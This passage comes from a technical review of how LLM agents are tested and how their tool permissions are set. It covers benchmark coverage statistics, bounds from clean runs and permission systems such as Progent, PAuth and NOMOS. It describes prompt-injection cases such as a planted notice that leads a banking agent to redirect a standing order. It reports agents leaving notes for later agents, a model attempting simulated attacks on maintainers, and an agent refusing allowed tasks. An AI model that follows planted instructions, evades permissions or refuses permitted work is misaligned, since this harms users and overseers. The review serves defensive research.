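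The harder problem is deciding whether a new failure is really new. Two cases may look different and have the same cause, or look alike and have different ones. Chen and colleagues count a failure as new if the safety rules needed for the old benchmark don't prevent it. The test has four steps:

1. For each case in the existing benchmark, an LLM writes a short rule that stops the agent's unsafe behaviour when added to its prompt.
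2. An algorithm selects a small set of rules that covers as many of the cases as possible, and a person removes duplicates.
3. The testers run the agent on the new cases, adding the rules to its prompt one at a time. After each addition, they drop the cases that have become safe.
4. The uncovered rate is the number of cases still unsafe at the end, divided by the number generated.

In one remaining case, which involves an invoice, the user asks the agent to reply to an email and use the payment link in that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded one. As with the redirected standing order, the agent uses a suitable tool with the wrong argument.

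Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to three benchmarks, with four environments from each and three models as the agent. Averaging their results over the four environments gives these uncovered rates:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

They summarise this as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour left uncovered. That is true of the overall average, about 31%, but not of every benchmark. On AgentHarm, none of the twelve combinations of environment and model reached 20%. The percentages are also shares of all the cases SafeAudit generated, including those the agent handled safely, so they don't measure what share of all possible unsafe calls a benchmark misses, and the total number of possible unsafe calls is unknown.

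The three models in the table date from 2024. Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger models on environments from Agent-SafetyBench. The uncovered rate was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 but 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. Since the benchmark was the same, its gaps can't be the only cause of uncovered calls. The rate also depends on how well a model applies a rule to a situation the rule doesn't quite describe, which is how Chen and colleagues explain GPT-5's lower rates. Models from late 2026 may well do better.

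The results are also uncertain because an LLM judge decides which runs are unsafe. The main judge is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that is 91.5% accurate on this kind of decision. Its 8.5% error rate is about as large as the uncovered rates for GPT-5, so those rates in particular could be quite far off. When the team used GPT-4.1 as the judge for four environments with GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% in one and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% in another. SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than a simpler way of generating tests, whichever judge the team used.

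Some errors make the result too low. SafeAudit drops a case as soon as the judge labels one run safe, so one lucky safe run or one mistake by the judge removes the case permanently. For an inner bound, this understates what the agent can do, because an agent without the rules can still make a call that happened before they were added.

Chen and colleagues found that the uncovered rate rose as they generated more cases and then levelled off. The search may have been nearly complete, or the LLM may have stopped producing new kinds of cases. A different generator, or an attacker with a specific goal, might still find new failures.

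### What a test record is tied to

A test result depends on the whole agent and the test method, and changing any part of either can change the result a lot. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, for which Yang and colleagues reported an over-privileged rate of 55.9% on ToolPrivBench. Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% using the same 544 scenarios and the same basic prompt, but they ordered the tools differently and ran the model differently. In their study, Llama often responded to its first error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

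The agent software also affects which calls a model makes. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on 1,000 sets of related tasks. Each set includes a task that looks routine but requires an unauthorised action, and one that looks risky but is allowed. DeepSeek V4 Pro acted safely on 83.6% of the unauthorised tasks by itself and on 94.3% inside DeepSeek's own agent software. The same software lowered its completion of the allowed tasks from 55.9% to 45.6%.

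AgentBoundary also shows how a clean test record can mislead. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the unauthorised tasks but completed only 28.7% of the allowed ones. An agent that avoids anything that looks risky will make few different calls in tests. If the deployer later makes it more helpful, with a new prompt or different software, it may make calls that did not appear in those tests.

Test results also change between model versions. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and says that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised attack target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. That result covers only one kind of test. As Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out, Astra's system card also describes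 related behaviour in independent tests, where the model created false identities and attempted simulated attacks on maintainers of open-source software.

Teams that test the same agent can combine their findings. If one team observes the set of calls *O*₁ and another observes *O*₂, then *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ is also an inner bound on the calls the agent can make, and a call stays in it however many later runs don't produce that call. This only works if both teams record which model version, agent code, tools and tool descriptions they used. It also helps to record how hard they tried, including the number of attempts and whether the attacks adapted, because a call's absence means little without that information. Even after the developer replaces the model, the old record is a useful list of calls to test for first.

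## How much does a test record without failures prove?

A call that never appears in a test record may be impossible, rare, or common only on inputs the testers didn't try. Statistics can't distinguish these cases, but it can put an upper limit on how often the agent makes the call, provided the test runs resemble the runs the limit is meant to cover. The limit is easy to calculate, and most problems with such limits arise because the test runs don't meet that condition.

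### The limit after *n* clean runs

Suppose an agent makes an unwanted call, such as the redirect of standing order 6, with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without the call is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against large values of *p*. To turn this into a limit, we pick a small probability α, usually 5%, and reject every *p* that would have produced the clean record with a probability below α. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, so

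*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

For 300 clean runs and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.99%. At that rate, we would expect about 99 redirects in 10,000 runs.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning for drug trials in which nobody had a side effect. They often simplify it to the "rule of three", which puts the 95% limit at 3/*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early clinical trials, recommends an expression that works for any confidence level. At 99% confidence, for example, 300 clean runs give a limit of 1.52%.

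The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate is, the method gives a limit below that rate in at most 5% of tests. The probability that this particular agent's rate is under 1% also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test, so it need not be 95%. The 1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate could well be zero.

| Clean runs | 95% limit on the rate | Expected calls in 10,000 runs at that limit | Chance of this clean record if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
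| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 | 99.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 | 97.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 74.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 5.0% |

An agent that makes the redirect once in 10,000 runs will nearly always pass a test of 300 runs. A bank that runs it 10,000 times a month should still expect about one redirect a month. (*GenCtrl*'s sampling rule is a version of the same formula, but it divides the 5% between two outcomes. If only the redirect matters, 2,995 runs are enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000, instead of 3,688.)

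The formula also assumes that the testers would have noticed the call. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about harm from medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked before accepting a report of zero events. If a checker catches only 80% of redirects, the 0.99% limit applies to the redirects it catches, and the limit for all redirects is 1.24%.

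### A clean record from an event that does happen

Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, ran an audit of test workflows that included cases with a known right answer. One subject was a simple program, not a language model, that attempted eight operations in random order. In one setting, each of the last four operations required all of the first four. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 576 work, so the program had a 1 in 70 chance of completing the task. It completed none of 256 trials. (Completing the task plays the part of the unwanted call here.)

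A program with a 1.43% chance of success fails 256 times in a row about 2.5% of the time, so this result was unlucky but not extraordinary. After 256 runs without a success, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.16%, which is below the true rate. The method can set the limit too low in up to 5% of tests, so a deployer who computes separate limits for hundreds of different calls may get some that are too low.

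In another setting only one order worked, and the program again completed none of 256 trials. The two records were identical, although the true success rates differed by a factor of 576.

The audit also shows how easy it is to overcount runs. In the 1 in 70 setting, the program ran 6,144 times because the design reused each of the 256 random orders in 24 variants of the task. The variants made no difference to this program, so there were only 256 independent trials. Putting 6,144 into the formula would give a limit of 0.05%, almost thirty times too low. Agent tests have the same problem when they repeat a few inputs many times. For example, 300 runs might consist of 30 notices read ten times each. If the agent nearly always treats a given notice the same way, the evidence about new notices is closer to 30 runs, for which the limit is 9.5%.

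Some common ways of measuring uncertainty don't work on a record without failures. The bootstrap, for example, resamples the recorded results to see how much they vary, but if the record contains no failures, neither will any resample. Anand and colleagues got an interval of zero width this way, and they warn against reading it as proof that failure is impossible.

### Records with some failures

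If the agent made the unwanted call *k* times in *n* runs, the upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer calls would have had probability α:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* runs contain the call. The limit is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. When *k* = 0, the sum has one term and gives the formula for clean runs. One redirect in 300 runs raises the 95% limit from 0.99% to 1.57%, and two raise it to 2.08%.

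The interval also has a lower end, calculated from the chance of *k* or more calls. The usual two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper end after 300 clean runs is 1.22%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided limit. Anyone comparing two published limits should check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

One failure is enough to put the call in the inner bound, and after that the interval only concerns how often the call happens. But a developer who sees a failure usually changes the prompt and reruns the tests. If the same cases eventually pass, the new record doesn't support the usual limit, because the developer has selected a prompt that does well on those cases.

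*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to correct for this in filters where an LLM reads each input and blocks what its system prompt specifies. The first method generates 20 candidate prompts from one set of data, tests them all on another, and divides the permitted probability of error by 20. If that probability is 5% in total, a prompt that misses none of 300 attacks gets an upper limit of 1.98% on its miss rate. The second method rewrites prompts in response to the test results, but receives those results only through a procedure that restricts how much each answer reveals.

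On fresh data, every prompt that either method certified missed no more than the target share of attacks. But the targets were loose, allowing 10% to 30% of attacks to be missed. The first method could not certify any prompt in 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings.

### Actions that need several steps

Some harmful actions require several steps to all succeed. An agent with a shell, for example, might have to find the bank credential, connect to the bank, write a valid request and get around a limit on the amount. Testers can start the agent at each step from a prepared state, which gives them evidence about late steps that the agent would rarely reach by itself.

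Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call a test record a clean sheet when the agent fails every attempt at every step. They ask how many attempts the agent can have in deployment before such a record stops being reassuring. In their example, from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They want to keep the chance of completing all four steps to at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

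The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails a step. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record supports 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, the same record supports only 10.

Both figures start from the same calculation. If the steps have success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the chance of seeing no successes in ten attempts at each step is the product of the four terms (1 − *p*ᵢ)¹⁰. We reject every combination that makes this less than 2.5%. Among the rest, the chance of passing all four steps in a row is highest when each step has the same success probability, 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.81%. That chance is then about 1 in 16,600.

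When failures reset progress, the agent needs an unbroken run of successes. With *k* steps and *B* attempts, that run can start in *B* − *k* + 1 places, so

P(completion) ≤ (*B* − *k* + 1) × *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₖ.

For four steps, this reaches 1% at 169 attempts. Adding up the chances for all the starting places slightly overstates the total, and a computer-assisted proof raises the figure to 185 attempts.

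When the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, which need not be consecutive. If each attempt has an 8.81% chance of success, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

The gap grows with the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a deployer wants to allow a million attempts at a four-step action, with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them leads to completion. The tests would need about 1,200 failed attempts if each failure resets the agent's progress, and about 16 million if it doesn't. Wiping the agent's files, memory and open sessions after each failure therefore makes the same test record much stronger evidence that the agent won't complete the action. The wipe has to be complete, which can be hard if the agent has internet access. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, agents left notes on GitHub that later agents used.

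All these figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before that step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test doesn't check it. An agent that reaches the third step by itself may have learned something on the way that an agent placed there by the testers hasn't. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't complete the task by a route that skips a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step estimates sometimes understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

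A shared cause can break the assumption that steps succeed independently, even when the average success rates are right. Suppose something makes every step succeed in 1% of deployments, and every step fails in the rest. Each step then has an average success rate of 1%. Multiplying the rates for a two-step action gives 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 100. Hostile text that guides the agent through the whole action would be such a cause.

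One can compute the highest total risk that any correlation would allow, instead of multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) does this for monitors that rely on imperfect components, such as a detector of personal data. The method puts a Clopper-Pearson limit on each component's failure rate and then bounds the chance that the agent violates a policy. In one example, two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of mentioning a protected company. The chance that at least one does is 59% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 70% if they are not. A monitor that checks each message separately against a 50% threshold would let both through.

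### Estimating very rare calls

It takes a great many clean runs to learn about very rare events. To estimate a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% of that value, a tester would need around 100 billion ordinary runs. A widely used agent could run that many times, so such rates may matter.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a rare event's probability by sampling from a different model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of a language model to produce the rare event much more often, and then correct for the modification. If the original model produces an output *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and the copy produces it with probability *q*(*y*), each output sampled from the copy counts as *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) if it contains the event and zero if it doesn't. The estimate is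 the average of these values over all samples.

Suppose the copy makes a certain call in 200 of 1,000 runs, and each of those 200 outputs is 2,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. Each output then counts as 1/2,000 of a call, so the original's estimated rate is 0.1 calls per 1,000 runs, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every relevant output, but a single estimate can still be far too low. The copy may have learned one way of making the call and rarely use another that the original model uses more often. The sample will then probably miss those outputs, and the weights of the others will be similar enough to make the estimate look reliable. Yang and colleagues therefore say that the observed weights can't establish that the sample covered every path. The method is useful for estimating roughly how rare a call is, but it doesn't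 give an upper limit like the one for clean runs.

They tested it on 319 events, none of them tool calls, with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. For most events, they used the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because they could calculate its true probability separately. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples after training were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. The method saved much less computing time on events that needed three tokens in any order, reducing it by at most a factor of 11 compared with ordinary sampling.

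The method also needs the model's weights, so a deployer who uses a model through its provider's service can't apply it. And it holds the input fixed, so for the rent agent it would estimate how often the model redirects order 6 after reading one particular notice. That notice can be hostile, but somebody has to supply it.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the agent makes the redirect after reading notice *x*. A test on sampled notices puts an upper limit on the average of *p*(*x*) over the distribution that the notices came from. An attacker looks for the notice with the highest *p*(*x*), which can be large even when the average is small. Suppose one notice in a million makes the agent redirect the order every time, and the others never do. A test with 300 sampled notices would almost certainly record no failures. The limit of 0.99% would be correct, but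 an attacker who found one of the bad notices would still succeed every time.

This objection applies to every limit in this section that comes from sampled inputs, and more samples from the same distribution don't resolve it. Jawad and colleagues say their certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt, but they tested an attacker who could submit many variants of each attack and needed only one to get past the filter. Two filter prompts from conventional optimisers missed 37% and 33% of attacks on a single try. The first missed 80% when the attacker had 40 tries, and the second reached 80% at 100 tries. A prompt certified for a 10% target missed at most 7% even with 100 tries. This is a good result, but the same prompt also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, and the certificate doesn't cover repeated tries.

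Solko-Breslin and colleagues make the assumption at a different point. Their bound holds for any correlation between component failures, but only if an attacker can't make the components fail more often. They suggest that this condition could be met if the components read only trusted input or are robust by design, and they leave checking it to others. It is a strong assumption for an agent that reads letters from strangers.

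The test can still cover an attacker who adapts if each trial is a whole attack by a specified program instead of a single notice. The program may revise its text after every failure, up to, say, 200 attempts. Attempts within a trial depend on each other, but the trials are independent if the program starts afresh on a newly sampled task each time, so the formula applies to trials. If the program fails in all 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds on less than 1% of such tasks. The 300 trials take up to 60,000 attempts in total.

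*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) uses this design for agents that choose from a registry where anyone can publish tools. In each trial, an LLM-based generator adds misleading tools to the registry over ten rounds and has access to the agent's choice from the previous round. The agent passes only if it makes an acceptable choice in all ten rounds. From 1,000 trials, the method computes a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the pass rate.

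The limit was about 20% for the two hardest kinds of misleading tool, whereas the same models chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time in a single round without added tools. In a scenario more relevant to permissions, the agent failed if it chose a tool with administrator rights for a user without those rights. The limit for Llama-3.1-8B was 65%, so with 95% confidence, it failed at least 35% of these trials. The main tests used four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

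These certificates show that an agent is fragile, and that finding still holds against stronger attackers. A stronger attacker could always use the same generator, so its best attack would be at least as successful as the one in the test. Yeon and colleagues accordingly say that a stronger generator could lower the limit.

A certificate of safety doesn't carry over in this way, and their comparison shows how misleading it could be. With the same number of queries, the limit for one of the hardest scenarios was 37% with a generator that couldn't see the agent's choices and 20% with one that could. A deployer who had measured safety against the first generator would have underestimated the second.

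The kind of attack matters as well as its strength. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) bases a certificate for SmoothLLM on a curve showing how attack success falls as more characters are altered. The curve has to be fitted separately for each model and type of attack. A few altered characters stop attacks that depend on an exact string, but they don't remove the meaning of a prompt, which is what attacks rely on when they use an LLM to rephrase a harmful request persuasively. A certificate fitted to the first type would therefore overstate the protection against the second.

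For the rent agent, such a test could at most show something like "this attack program, with 200 attempts, redirects order 6 in less than 1% of tasks". That limit applies to a real attacker only if the attacker is no better than the program, and the test record contains no evidence about that.

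## How are permissions written, and from what evidence?

A permission layer needs rules before the agent makes a call, when the deployer rarely has a full estimate of what the agent could do. Published methods start from evidence that is easier to get, such as the user's request, a company's written policy or the code of the tools. Most estimate what the task needs, and only a few use an estimate of what the agent or its tools could do.

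### Where access can be narrowed

The coarsest way to set permissions is to choose which tools to offer the model. Leaving a tool out limits the agent only if the agent code also rejects calls to that tool.

A permission layer can also change what it allows from one step to the next. For example, it could let the agent update a standing order once after reading the landlord's notice, then block further updates. Permissions in AC4A, an access control system for agents, do not expire this way. Sharma and Grossman (2026) point out in *AC4A* that if a user grants write access to a calendar day so that the agent can change one event, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another.

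Limits on arguments can allow the rent update and block the redirect of standing order 6, as the fixed list of order numbers did. Limits on returned data restrict what the model sees. When an agent operates a web page, AC4A covers the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees them, so an agent with access only to June's calendar can't read July's. Hiding data doesn't always prevent a call, though. Even if the bank's tool listed only order 7, a hostile notice could give the agent the number 6.

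Finally, an agent may start other programs or agents, which need limits of their own. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under restrictions that the operating system enforces on files, network access and user rights. Every process the agent starts inherits these restrictions, so the agent can't escape them by launching another program. Sub-agents are harder to restrict because, as Surapani and colleagues note, they may have their own credentials and memory. A well-designed system gives each sub-agent less authority than the agent that started it. For example, a sub-agent that only reads the notice would get just the file reader.

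### Rules drafted from the request

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool, allow or forbid it, and set conditions on its arguments. Before the agent starts, an LLM drafts these rules from the user's request and the list of tools. The LLM hasn't yet seen any outside text, so instructions planted there can't influence the draft. Ordinary code then checks each tool call, applies the forbidding rules first, and refuses anything that no rule allows.

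Often the request doesn't contain enough information to finish the job. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the policy has to be expanded to allow both. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and following it would also require expanding the policy.

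Progent lets an LLM propose changes as new information arrives, but doesn't trust it to approve them. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this condition. Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

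This guarantee is relative to the last approved policy. If the first draft lets the rent agent make any change to any standing order, the redirect of order 6 is allowed from the start. The solver would even accept an update that permitted only the redirect, because it permits fewer actions than the draft. If the first draft allows only reading the notice, the next update needs approval, and the approver has to notice which order it covers.

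In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval. For the main results, Shi, He and colleagues assumed a careless user who accepts every expansion. That is a fair worst case, but the solver's protection has no effect when every expansion passes, so those results mostly measure how well the LLM writes policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related concern, that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this from happening without approval, but somebody still has to review the request properly.

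A policy drafted from the request also can't specify the value of an argument that the request leaves out. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran the automatic version of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and examined the 16 attacks that still succeeded. All of them came from four tasks in which the user asked to pay a bill or send a refund but didn't give the recipient's account number. The policy didn't restrict the recipient, so it allowed payments to the attacker's account.

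### Exact calls from a signed request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth as an alternative to OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act on a user's account with another service. An OAuth permission (a "scope") usually covers an operation, such as making transfers, without fixing the amount or recipient. PAuth is designed to work out these exact arguments in advance.

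With PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service works out which calls to expect. Suppose the user writes, "If my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." An LLM on Chase's side translates this into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code then extracts the part that determines the transfer and turns it into a rule that allows a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance, if the balance exceeds $1,000. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi but asks the user before paying $301 or paying anyone else.

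A value that the agent must take from a document gets a placeholder that no actual value matches, so the service asks the user. Of 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, 71 ran without such a question. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues then reworded the other 29. In a version of the rent task, for example, they added that the payment with the subject "Rent" should be set to 1,200. All 100 tasks then ran without questions, and PAuth stopped all 634 calls that deviated from the tasks.

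To reword the rent task, the agent would in practice read the notice, put the new rent into the task, and ask the user to confirm and sign it. If the notice contained a planted figure of 12,000, only the user could catch it. PAuth's security depends on the explicit assumption that the user reviews every task carefully. PAuth also requires each service to see the task text, which the user may not want.

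The translation into code can go wrong too. Two of the paper's authors inspected the rules for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but one of the printed examples looks doubtful. In it, a user who has moved wants the standing order for rent to pay a new landlord. The rule matches only an order that already pays the new landlord's account, so an order that still pays the old landlord wouldn't match, and the bank would query the correct call. That error would be safe, as Sharma, Jiang and colleagues expect most translation mistakes to be.

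### Permissions over resources

AC4A attaches permissions to resources, such as "June 2026 in the calendar", so that the same permission applies whether the agent calls a tool or uses a web page. For tool calls, the application supplies two functions. The first converts each call and its arguments into the permissions the call needs. The second subtracts the permissions granted from those needed, and the call goes ahead only if none are left.

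Sharma and Grossman designed AC4A to enforce permissions, and they leave open what good permissions would be. The user can set permissions by hand, have an LLM draft them from a sentence, or let the system infer them from the request. In the most automatic mode, an LLM keeps adding permissions until the call succeeds, which Sharma and Grossman say isn't secure.

Even with the right permissions, AC4A enforces the wrong limit if the application's conversion function is wrong, for example if it maps a call to January's events when the call actually reads until mid-February. The limits also depend on how the application defines its resources. As with the fixed list of order numbers, write access to order 7 alone would still let the agent change the recipient, unless the bank treated the recipient as a separate resource. The current version of AC4A can't express a limit on the amount.

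### Can models choose a minimal set?

Progent and AC4A's automatic modes depend on an LLM to identify what a task needs. AuthBench, the benchmark in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tests that ability on its own (PAuth's test set has the same name but is unrelated). A model receives a task and a description of a terminal environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. The benchmark has 120 tasks with human-reviewed permission labels. Programs check both whether the task still works and whether an attack succeeds. Both checks are necessary because a policy could pass the first by allowing everything or the second by forbidding everything. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which mentions AuthBench in a review of such work, reports that authorization errors remain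 widespread in deployed coding agents, even those using frontier models.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a simpler version of the problem, where the model only picks from existing permissions. The tests used synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. Proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality in choosing the smallest sufficient set of permissions, and open models reached 20–34%. These models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

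MiniScope itself makes this choice with an optimisation program. It takes the OAuth scopes that a service already defines, each allowing a group of tool calls, and ranks them by how many tools they allow. When the agent submits a plan, integer programming (a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices) finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every planned call. The user approves any new scope. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate of confirmation requests ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

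The solver's answer is optimal only for the plan it receives, and that plan comes from the untrusted agent, so the user has to notice anything odd in it. The scopes also limit how precise the permissions can be. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't directly prevent hostile text from causing further calls within a scope the user has granted. The rent update and the redirect use the same tool, so they would share a scope, and MiniScope would allow both.

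### Rules compiled from a written policy

Companies often have written policies, such as a ban on changing the cheapest class of airline ticket. NOMOS compiles these policies into rules once, before deployment, so no LLM is involved in deciding whether to allow each call the agent makes.

An LLM reads each sentence of the policy and proposes rules, choosing each rule's condition from a fixed vocabulary that a person has prepared. It goes through the policy five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. Ordinary code checks every candidate against the tool schemas. One retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, which would have stopped every conversation. The check removed those two tools from the rule.

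Yu and colleagues counted the structural defects in two domains of a customer-service benchmark:

| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
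| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

Many candidates are repeats across the five runs, so there are fewer than 29 distinct bad rules. After removing duplicates and minority proposals, NOMOS kept 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. A larger frontier model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates depended on an argument the tool didn't have.

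These checks catch rules that can't work, but they miss rules that work and are wrong. For example, a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The LLM reversed this, writing a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. To find such errors, Yu and colleagues apply the rules to recorded conversations of the unprotected agent. In the runs where that agent had completed its task, this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

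The replay catches rules that are too strict but not ones that are too lax, because a lax rule refuses little or nothing in the recordings and so passes. The schema checks test each rule separately, so they can miss two rules that block each other.

The written policy for banking lets the agent pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. The compiled rule blocked every payment to the attacker in the four tasks where Progent had failed. It also blocked a legitimate bill payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent diverted a planted payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the policy allows.

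A fixed policy can permit calls that nobody requested. For example, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues note that a $500 spending limit would let an agent pay $499 when the user had asked it to pay $100.

### Tracking where an argument came from

NOMOS's banking rule depends on where an account number appeared. CaMeL applies this idea to the whole agent. Sharma and Grossman describe it as a design that uses two LLMs and taint tracking to prevent untrusted data from taking over the agent's sequence of actions. A policy then determines which data may reach which sensitive operations.

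For the rent task, such a policy could let the agent take the amount from the notice but not the recipient. This would block the redirect even if the hostile text included a convincing reason for it. But it wouldn't stop a planted rent of 12,000, because that figure comes from the same document as the correct one. Someone also has to write the policy, and the redesign can make the agent less useful. Yu and colleagues cite drops of 3 to 32 percentage points in the share of tasks completed, depending on the model.

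### Permissions based on tool code

The methods so far mostly assume that a tool does what its description states. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives permissions from the tool's code instead. In its example, a tool described as writing a file also sends the tool's name and the file's size to a metrics service. Static analysis finds both effects and puts them in a summary, which the tool server sends to the user's application. If the user's policy forbids network access, the application refuses the call.

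As with ACaM, the analysis can't determine a file path that the tool receives only when it is called, so a policy such as "write only in the project folder" would rule out the tool. To avoid this, the developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which receives the limits for that call and checks the actual path. A further analysis confirms that every effect goes through a sandbox and that the tool's code doesn't change the limits before they reach it.

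This combination makes an outer bound on the tool's effects precise enough for a permission. However, the tool's developer must cooperate, and a remote server must prove that it is running the analysed code. Adam and colleagues also assume that the policy already exists. They have tried the approach on one real tool server so far.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines code analysis with tests to find excessive actions in agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. One real skill tracks periods of concentrated work and charts them, but it also tells the agent to collect the user's command history and send data to an outside Telegram account. SkillScope builds a graph of the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and selects those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates user tasks from the graph and runs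 each one with the suspicious action removed. An action is excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it, or if the task succeeds without it.

Of 68,312 public skills, 8,328 had at least one suspicious action, and the tests confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 (about 10% of the total). SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that such an action runs only when the task requires it. In the evaluation, this removed 89% of the excessive actions and didn't break any legitimate tasks.

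A weakness in the definition of an unnecessary action is that it is based on removing one action at a time. If a skill looks up the same fact in two places, the task still succeeds when either lookup is removed, so both seem unnecessary even though the task needs one of them. The generated tasks may also miss a use for which the action is essential. These problems are presumably why Wu and colleagues put conditions on excessive actions instead of deleting them.

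### Lists of forbidden commands

Coding agents with a shell often use a simpler rule. A denylist names the commands that the agent may never run, and an allowlist names those it may always run. The agent asks the user about everything else. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) cites data showing that users approve 93% of these requests, so the denylist provides most of the protection. Some agents ask an LLM for approval instead of the user. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Anthropic's system for this missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

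A denylist blocks commands by matching their text, but its author wants to prevent their effects. An operating system offers many ways to read or delete a file, so the list has to cover all of them.

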